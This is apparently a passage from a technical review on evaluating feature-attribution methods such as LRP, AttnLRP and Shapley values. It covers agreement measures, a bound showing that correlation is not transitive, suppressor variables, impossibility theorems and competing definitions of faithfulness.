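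In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues added several measures that use only each map's top $k$ tokens. Feature agreement is the share of these tokens that the two maps have in common. Sign agreement also requires the common tokens to have the same sign, rank agreement requires the same rank, and signed rank agreement requires both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) specifies that the ranking uses absolute values, so a strongly negative token can be in the top $k$.

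Here are an invented reference and three candidate maps:

| Token | Reference | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| acting | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| plot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| thin | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

And this is how well each candidate agrees with the reference:

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
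| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Top-two feature agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Top-two sign agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation of absolute values | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Each candidate scores highest on at least one measure. Map A swaps two small scores, which barely changes its Pearson correlation but greatly lowers its rank correlation. Map B has the right order, though it gives "but" almost as much importance as "superb". Map C matches the reference perfectly when signs are ignored. Maps B and C are both unsuitable for someone who wants to know whether "thin" counted against the verdict.

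*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) prefers Pearson correlation to rank correlation for comparing attribution maps. In its example, two maps of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" both give "great" by far the highest score but put the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation between the maps is −0.43, while Pearson's is 0.99. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Pearson was higher than Kendall for every pair of methods. Between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a related method, Pearson was 0.54 and Kendall 0.31 on single film-review sentences.

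Their example is convincing, but the experiment is weaker evidence because the two measures have different scales. In normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.36, so unimportant words don't explain most of the gap. The start-marker example also shows the opposite danger, that a single large score can hide disagreement about everything else, since Spearman's correlation rises only from −0.80 to −0.03. It seems best to report a Pearson correlation, a rank correlation and a signed top-$k$ measure together, since all three can be computed from the same two maps.

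### Why agreement does not carry over

A candidate map that agrees closely with an LRP map may still agree poorly with leave-one-out scores. Suppose that, on one input, the candidate has a correlation of 0.8 with the LRP map, and the LRP map has a correlation of 0.52 with the leave-one-out scores, which was CP-LRP's average on BERT for single sentences. The candidate's correlation with the leave-one-out scores can then be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.93.

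The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves the general result. If the candidate's correlation with the reference is $a$ and the reference's correlation with the leave-one-out scores is $b$, the candidate's correlation with those scores lies between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

To see why, subtract the mean from each list of scores and rescale it to length 1, so that a correlation becomes a dot product. Then split the candidate $m$ and the leave-one-out scores $\ell$ into a part that follows the reference $r$ and a remainder:

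$$m=a\,r+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;u,\qquad \ell=b\,r+\sqrt{1-b^2}\;v$$

The remainders $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are uncorrelated with $r$. Multiplying out gives

$$m\cdot\ell=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;(u\cdot v)$$

and $u\cdot v$ can be anything from −1 to 1. With 0.8 and 0.52, the first term is 0.416 and the square root is 0.512. Whether the candidate is any good therefore depends largely on $u\cdot v$, which measures whether it captures what the reference misses. Comparing the candidate with the reference provides no information about that.

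| Candidate and reference | Reference and leave-one-out | Candidate and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.41 to 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.98 |

Closer agreement with a mediocre reference raises a candidate map's worst-case accuracy but lowers its best-case accuracy. A benchmark of this kind therefore penalises any method that is more accurate than its reference. For example, the leave-one-out scores themselves, submitted as a candidate map, would get only 0.52 against the reference and lose to the map with 0.8.

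The bound also holds for correlations averaged over many inputs, as long as all three averages use the same inputs, because the rescaled maps can be placed end to end and treated as one long map. The bound guarantees a positive correlation only when $a^2+b^2$ exceeds 1. With $b=0.52$, $a$ must be above 0.85, and with AttnLRP's $b=0.22$ on the same sentences, $a$ must be above 0.97.

The post also proves that the average result is $ab$, here 0.42, if the lists of scores point in random directions apart from the two given correlations. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but scores from attribution methods don't point in random directions. Gradient times input and LRP both multiply by the token's embedding, so a token with a large embedding may get a large score from both. That would raise their agreement without bringing either closer to the leave-one-out scores.

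Agreement between attribution methods doesn't carry over from one model to another either. Neely and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT on 500 film-review sentences and found a Kendall correlation of 0.87 on an LSTM but only 0.05 on DistilBERT. Across five datasets, the average correlation between methods that were not closely related was 0.43 on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT.

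The training procedure can also affect how well attribution methods agree. Jukić and colleagues added a training term that keeps a model's internal vectors close to its word embeddings. On one dataset, this raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT from 0.31 to 0.57, with no change to the methods themselves.

### A substitute for AttnLRP on EEG models

*Beyond Accuracy* relies on agreement found in some models also holding in others. It tested six large pretrained EEG models and one small conventional network on ten datasets, and used AttnLRP to see which electrodes mattered. It left out one large model that had failed to learn most tasks, and AttnLRP was unusable on two of the other five large models.

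In NeuroRVQ, the vectors entering the transformer have entries of only about 0.01. The epsilon rule then divided by numbers close to zero, and relevance grew roughly a hundredfold in each block, or by a factor of about $10^{24}$ over 12 blocks. In BrainOmni, an early stage replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, which blocks the backward pass.

To justify using gradient times input for these two models, the study cites the method's agreement with AttnLRP on the other four networks. It also cites earlier work in which both methods passed randomisation tests and found the right features in simulated EEG data.

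The agreement was judged by eye, with no correlation reported, and people can differ a lot in their visual judgements of attribution maps. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, two people classified whether maps and related graphs explained a model's failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71% of instruction-following failures, 50% of mathematics failures and 47% of coding failures.

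The EEG maps are also averages of absolute scores over time, trials and repeated training runs, using only confident, correct predictions. Averaging can make two methods appear to agree even if they disagree on every trial. Suppose AttnLRP puts all the relevance on electrode 1 in one trial and on electrode 2 in the next, while gradient times input does the reverse. Both methods' averages then give each electrode half the relevance.

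The most serious problem is that the agreement between gradient times input and relevance propagation comes from models that don't need a substitute for relevance propagation. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse in the study, spreading relevance over the whole scalp. This could be a property of BrainOmni or of gradient times input, and agreement on four other networks doesn't tell us which.

In the study's removal experiments on a dataset of hand and foot movements, the researchers set the signals from electrodes over the relevant brain region to zero. Accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points for NeuroRVQ and 24.7 for BrainOmni, compared with 4.4 and 6.0 for a control region. Part of the drop came from the zeros themselves, since leaving the electrodes out of the input lowered accuracy by only 16.3 and 12.1 points, but both models evidently depend on that region. Removing electrodes one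 at a time and correlating the accuracy losses with the maps would test the substitute directly, without AttnLRP.

### Comparing LRP variants on language-model failures

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* used AttnLRP and checked whether its results depended on that choice. For 60 random failures from four benchmarks, it ranked the input tokens with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and a plain gradient, then masked the top-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

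| | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens masked | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Failures in which the prediction changed | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Share of attribution on the top ten tokens | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The study concludes that the two LRP variants perform comparably and that either could have been the reference. The masking results support this. The last two rows are less useful because they measure how concentrated a map is. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all tokens have equal scores and approaches 1 if one token has all the attribution. A map that put all its attribution on an irrelevant token would score very well on both.

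AttnLRP and CP-LRP can perform comparably even if their maps differ. AttnLRP might highlight "commas" and CP-LRP "not allowed", and both would score well if masking those words changed the prediction. The study does not report a correlation or overlap between the two sets of maps, so its results cannot show how similar they are.

It also lacks a random map, which makes the gradient's 3.7 hard to judge. The models were small, and masking a few arbitrary tokens in a short prompt might change many of their predictions. A changed prediction counts as a success even if the new one is also wrong. The cases were also favourable, because they included only failures with a clear first error and a replacement token that led to a correct answer, which made up 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark.

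### Choosing LRP rules for single-cell models

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) tested its LRP rules before relying on them. For each model that classifies cells, the researchers used the area between the perturbation curves to choose an attribution method and then its rules.

| Model | LRP, attention as in CP-LRP | LRP, attention as in AttnLRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Attention rollout | Random |
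|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.121 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.268 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

Both LRP variants beat every other method on all three models, but which variant was better depended on the model. The researchers used AttnLRP's rules for Pythia and scGPT and CP-LRP's treatment of attention for Gemma 2. Choosing AttnLRP for all three because of its reputation would have given them a somewhat worse reference for Gemma 2.

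The table also gives reason for caution about the EEG study's use of gradient times input as a substitute for AttnLRP. Gradient times input did worse than random scores on two of these models, although LRP worked well on them, so whether it can replace AttnLRP depends on the model.

A second experiment used simulated cells and a model that predicts how a cell responds to a change in one gene's activity. One of the model's inputs identifies the changed gene. Deleting this input lowered the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depends on it. The relevance that LRP gave this input had an absolute rank correlation of 0.814 with the resulting changes in the output. This is good evidence about the size of the effects, but not about their signs.

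The researchers also recomputed the maps using CP-LRP's treatment of attention instead of AttnLRP's. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.999 when relevance went back to the genes of the same cell and 0.946 when it went back to all the cells in a set. These figures are encouraging, but the change affected only the two-layer transformer on top of a 12-layer network. Changing the rules throughout the model could well have made a larger difference.

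### Conditions for a defensible reference

An LRP map should be tested on the model being studied before it serves as the reference for that model. The evaluator should first check that relevance doesn't explode or vanish, as it did on NeuroRVQ, and then compare the map with measured effects on a sample of inputs. If the LRP map has a correlation of 0.9 with those effects, a candidate map that has a correlation of 0.8 with the LRP map is guaranteed a correlation of at least 0.46 with the effects on the same inputs. Since the effects have already been measured on that sample, the evaluator should also test the candidate against them directly. The LRP comparison is then mainly useful for inputs that are too long or too numerous for removal tests.

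The validation should test the reference on the kind of effect the candidate is supposed to capture. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three definitions of faithfulness, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations differently. A reference that passes a cumulative removal test may therefore be a poor guide to single-token effects. On BERT, AttnLRP had a larger area between the curves than CP-LRP for single sentences, but its correlation with leave-one-out scores was less than half that of CP-LRP.

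Agreement between LRP variants gives a practical ceiling for the comparison. If AttnLRP and CP-LRP correlate at 0.7 on some model, candidates that score 0.70 and 0.75 against AttnLRP are effectively tied, and a score of 0.9 mostly shows that a candidate shares AttnLRP's particular choices. AttnLRP's maps of the two equivalent networks that You and colleagues built correlated at only 0.79, so a candidate that scores 0.79 against one map matches it as well as the other map does. To find the ceiling for a deep model, the evaluator should change the rules in every layer.

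A random map's score is the baseline for comparison, and it is not always zero. Two random selections of the top $k$ tokens out of $n$ share an expected fraction $k/n$ of their tokens, so in a 54-token prompt two random top tens have about two tokens in common. With five tokens, 21 of the 120 possible orderings match the reference at least as well as map A, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.6.

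Random scores can still be too easy to beat. In the simulated cells, the researchers knew which genes regulated which others, and checked whether high relevance scores matched these links. When they marked only the links to the genes that responded most strongly, LRP easily beat randomly chosen targets, but it did not significantly beat rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. LRP had found the genes that responded strongly, but not which of them the altered gene regulated directly. For text, a comparable control would shuffle the reference's scores among the ordinary words and leave the start marker's score in place. For photographs, it could be a blob in the centre.

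Finally, the evaluator should use different scores to choose the reference and to judge the results. As with tuning $\gamma$, the selection can inflate the score used to make it, and a candidate that agrees with the chosen map may share whatever quirks raise that score. The single-cell study mostly avoids this problem because it uses the selected rules for a different question, whether the models rely on genes that biologists associate with each cell type. In the simulation, the researchers developed their analysis on one set of regulatory links and looked at a second set, with half the links rewired, only after fixing the procedure. The results were similar for both sets.

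## What counts as a correct explanation

Researchers disagree about what makes an attribution map correct, and anyone choosing a reference has to decide. Some want the scores to divide up the model's output. Others want them to predict what happens when the input changes, to satisfy formal axioms, or to pick out evidence that a person would recognise. A map can meet one of these standards and fail another, so people who use different standards can disagree about whether the same map is correct.

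### Four positions

Conservation is attractive because it gives the scores a unit. If "superb" has a score of +2.6 and the logit is 2.0, a reader can see that the rest of the review lowered the logit by 0.6. Without a fixed total, the reader can't tell how much of the output a map accounts for. But conservation fixes only the total. Sarpong and Commey point out that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all preserve a total but distribute it differently. Defenders of LRP can reply that its rules do more than preserve a total, since in a linear layer each input's share matches the effect of removing that input. This is a good reply, but it justifies the shares by removal effects, not by conservation.

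The most common approach in practice is to judge a map by the effects of interventions, which has the advantage that anyone can check a map by running the model. But removing one token, removing twenty, and removing one with attention frozen have different effects, and a single list of scores can't match them all. Defenders of this approach can answer that a map only has to match the intervention its user cares about. That seems right, but it means a single prediction can have more than one correct map.

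Sarpong and Commey favour axioms for comparing methods, because a method satisfies or violates an axiom regardless of the dataset, whereas a benchmark result may not carry over to another dataset. But axioms rarely narrow the options to one method, and when they do, someone has usually made the important choice beforehand. Shapley's 1953 theorem, for example, identifies a unique way to share a total among features, given a function that specifies the output when only some of them are present. It doesn't determine what should replace the missing features.

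Even an axiom that looks obvious may be wrong for some purposes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. One version of Shapley values gave a score to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with the model's inputs. This breaks the axiom that unused features get zero. Yet Chen and colleagues note that such a score could expose a model that relies on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. Researchers can still use axioms to rule out methods, as You and colleagues did with implementation invariance, provided the axioms suit the purpose.

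The argument for requiring a map to highlight evidence that people recognise is that people have to use the explanation. A radiologist will trust a diagnosis more if the map highlights tissue that looks cancerous. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that a model may use real statistical patterns that experts don't know about, so an expert may reject a correct map. They also cite studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. The best reply is to compare maps with human-marked evidence only where someone has confirmed that the model relies on that evidence, as with planted tokens.

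### An input that only cancels noise

The disagreement is easiest to see in a simple model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes two inputs, $x_1=\text{signal}+\text{noise}$ and $x_2=\text{noise}$. A model that computes $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the model receives 3 and 2 and outputs 1.

The basic LRP rule, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and leave-one-out with zero as the replacement all give the inputs scores of 3 and −2. Yet $x_2$ alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, because it improves predictions only by removing unwanted variation from another input. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age,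 so a good model uses age to correct for that.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider the score on a suppressor an error. One can split the LRP map into a part due to the signal and a part due to the noise:

$$(3,\,-2)=(1,\,0)+(2,\,-2)$$

The noise cancels when the model computes its output, but it remains in both of the map's scores. If the noise were 20, the scores would be 21 and −20 for the same output of 1, so the map would mostly show noise that the model had removed. Kindermans and colleagues consider 1 and 0 the correct scores. Their method, PatternAttribution, uses the data to estimate which part of each input varies with the output, and propagates relevance only to that part.

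Haufe and colleagues turn this into a general requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They worry about how people use the scores. If a hiring model uses a protected attribute only to remove its influence from the other inputs, a high score on that attribute looks like evidence of discrimination, even though the model is correcting for the attribute. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that a model may use a watermark in the same way, and that "correcting" such a model could needlessly reduce its performance. Removal tests don't help here, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse.

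On the other side, the score of −2 describes how the model behaves. If someone changes $x_2$ from 2 to 5 and leaves $x_1$ at 3, the output falls from 1 to −2. Chen and colleagues call such scores "true to the model" and argue that they suit most applications. In their example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know which inputs drove the bank's decision. They trained a model on real loans and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings that were true to the model than with rankings that followed correlations in the data. The data-based rankings worked better for finding which genes influence a simulated drug response.

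Each side is right about a different intervention. Editing $x_2$ alone changes the output, but changing the noise at its source changes both inputs and leaves the output the same. If the noise rises from 2 to 5, for example, the model receives 6 and 5 and still outputs 1. Someone editing a prompt or a spreadsheet makes the first kind of change, while a doctor treating a patient makes a change closer to the second kind.

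Data-based Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero value. Suppose the signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Someone who knows only that $x_1=3$ would expect an output of 1.5, someone who knows only $x_2$ would expect 0, and someone who knows both would expect 1. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed gives 1.25 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$, the suppressor.

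| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gradient times input, leave-one-out | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Data-based Shapley values | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Signal only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three maps satisfy conservation, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that several other methods also give suppressors a nonzero score, and that looking only at the top-ranked features typically doesn't solve the problem.

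The association property also has a serious weakness. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so both must score zero, although together they determine it completely. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out more generally that combinations of variables can carry information that no single variable has. The suppressor is another example, since $x_1=3$ alone leaves the signal uncertain, but adding $x_2=2$ determines it. The property is therefore too strict for anyone who wants to know what a model used, especially in language, where much depends on combinations of words.

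### What the impossibility results show

The theorems that appear to rule out any correct attribution method apply more narrowly than people often suppose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

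The theorem concerns someone who sees only these scores and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one input, for example whether raising it would raise or lower the output. Whatever test they use, its worst-case performance satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity the probability of ruling out one that is absent. Random guessing also achieves a sum of 1.

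Two models can get the same attribution score even if they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs its input. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling beyond it. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each model. But a slightly higher input would raise A's output and lower B's.

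The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes a model class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as neural networks generally can. The theorem does not show that the scores mislead on a typical trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with non-transformer networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

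The theorem does not cover LRP because LRP scores depend on how a network computes its function, not only on the function itself. For a network of rectifying units, the basic rule gives model A a score of 1 and model B a score of −2, both with the correct sign. B's sign is correct only because the remaining 3 stays with the biases. If the evaluator spread that 3 over the inputs to restore the total, B's score would also be 1, and the scores would not distinguish the two models.

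Later papers misreport this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey infer from it that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, which does not follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 model runs would reliably show whether a smooth enough model responds to small changes in ten pixels.

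Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature all at once. Their result concerns the average importance of features across retrained models, so it has little bearing on a token map for one trained transformer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) considers whether one score per feature can predict the output for every subset of the features, with missing features set to zero. It proves a lower bound on the total error for sums of two products that share some factors. The smallest case is $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ with all inputs equal to 1, which has an output of 2. The Shapley values of ½, 1 and ½ predict an output of 1 when only $x_1$ and $x_3$ are present, but the true output is 0. Their total error over all eight subsets is 4. The best possible scores are 0, 1 and 0, with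 a total error of 2, but they add up to only half the output. Any scores that add up to 2 have a total error of at least 4, so here conservation makes a map worse at predicting interventions.

Scoring groups of features solves the problem. A score of 1 for each of the pairs $x_1,x_2$ and $x_2,x_3$ predicts all eight outputs exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. But the terms of a trained transformer aren't given, so someone has to find suitable groups.

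The later paper on LRP by You and colleagues, which has the same lead author, summarises this as proof that no method that scores individual features can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs. That claim is broader than the theorem, which involves no data distribution; "correlated" here means that features appear in the same product. The lower bound in *Sum-of-Parts* also grows exponentially with the number of features, but this is less severe than it sounds because the number of subsets grows exponentially too. With 12 features there are 4,096 subsets, and the output is zero for nearly all of them, so a map of all zeros would have a total error of 32, or less than 0.01 per subset. The theorem does establish that one score per feature cannot be exact for every subset, even when the function is simple and fully known.

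### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out effects, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. For example, if a head attends to two tokens with the same value vector, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output as 0.9 and 0.1.

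Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what one means by explanation, since an explanation can be valid without being the only one. They also objected that choosing new weights for a single input after training does not show that a model could have learned to produce them. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and found that these weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones.

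Sarpong and Commey consider the debate unsettled. They see attention as at best a partial explanation, since it shows which tokens a model attends to but not why they matter for the output. You et al. say that the reply clarified when attention weights can be informative.

The comparison of LRP with leave-one-out scores resembles the dispute over whether attention "is" explanation. Attention's low agreement with gradients and leave-one-out effects counted against it only for readers who accepted those measures as references, and the same applies to AttnLRP's low correlation with leave-one-out scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter made progress by specifying what an alternative set of attention weights would have to achieve, which is more useful than arguing over the word "explanation".

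### Faithfulness relative to stated interventions

A proposal from 2026 builds this kind of specificity into the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a given model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance,

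$$\big|\Delta_{\text{observed}}-\Delta_{\text{predicted}}\big|\le\xi$$

and the model's training must have included inputs altered in this way, or otherwise prepared the model for them.

The attention head worked through earlier shows why naming the interventions matters. CP-LRP's scores for its two tokens exactly match the effects of removing each token alone if the evaluator freezes attention, but they are off by 2.643 and 0.120 if the head recomputes attention. The training condition would probably exclude freezing attention, because models don't normally train with attention weights copied from another input.

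The condition would also exclude many published removal tests, including those that set Llama 2's embeddings to zero. Madsen and colleagues meet it with their own model, Steerling-8B, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so text with gaps is ordinary input. This is a sensible answer to the worry about unfamiliar inputs, but it may make single removals less informative. A model trained to fill gaps can guess a missing word from its neighbours, so removing that word may change little.

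Each token's input score is the measured effect of masking that token, so the scores match single-token masking exactly by definition. Masking several tokens at once does test the scores. In the earlier example of a review with both "superb" and "excellent", removing either word alone has no effect, so the scores predict no change when both are removed, but the output falls by 1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the map is faithful when one word is removed but not when both are.

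The tolerance also has to suit the size of the effects. In a long document where no single word changes the logit by more than 0.05, a map of all zeros would count as faithful at a tolerance of 0.1. Reporting the error of an all-zero map next to that of the real map would show whether the scores are any more accurate than zeros.

### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey's proposal, also from 2026, is less demanding because it doesn't require a specially trained model. They argue that every additive attribution depends on choices that readers rarely see: what a missing feature means, what the input is compared with, the path between them, which perturbations count as nearby, and how a method conserves what it distributes. Their ten-item checklist is meant to make researchers state these choices. They consider dependence on a baseline a failure only if the researcher doesn't name the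 baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

When two methods disagree, the researcher can first check that both explain the same output in the same units, compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and measure any approximation error. It makes sense to report a substantive disagreement only after these checks. They would probably show that many published disagreements come from methods measuring different things.

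The five choices are too coarse for relevance propagation. LRP is an example of only one of them, the conservation rule, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the choice of what quantity to propagate. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both propagate the logit and aim to conserve it, yet AttnLRP found the annotated answers on Mixtral far more often. A useful report would also need to give the rule for each type of layer, the value and version of $\gamma$, the treatment of attention, biases and position vectors, and the score of the start-of-text marker.

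Neither proposal settles who is right about the suppressor. Even if a researcher reported every choice behind the scores of 3 and −2, and showed that the scores predict the effect of editing each input without error, Haufe and colleagues would still object that −2 misleads anyone who takes it as evidence about the signal. But the two claims would no longer conflict, since one describes the model's response to an edited input and the other a relationship in the data. "AttnLRP is more faithful than CP-LRP" would likewise become a claim about particular models, interventions and error sizes, which an experiment can test.

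Haufe and colleagues would choose the question an explanation should answer by starting with the people who need it. In their examples, a regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which inputs the model doesn't use and could do without. Removal effects answer the developer's question fairly directly. The regulator and the physician also need to know how the inputs relate to each other and to the target, and they can't calculate that from the model alone.
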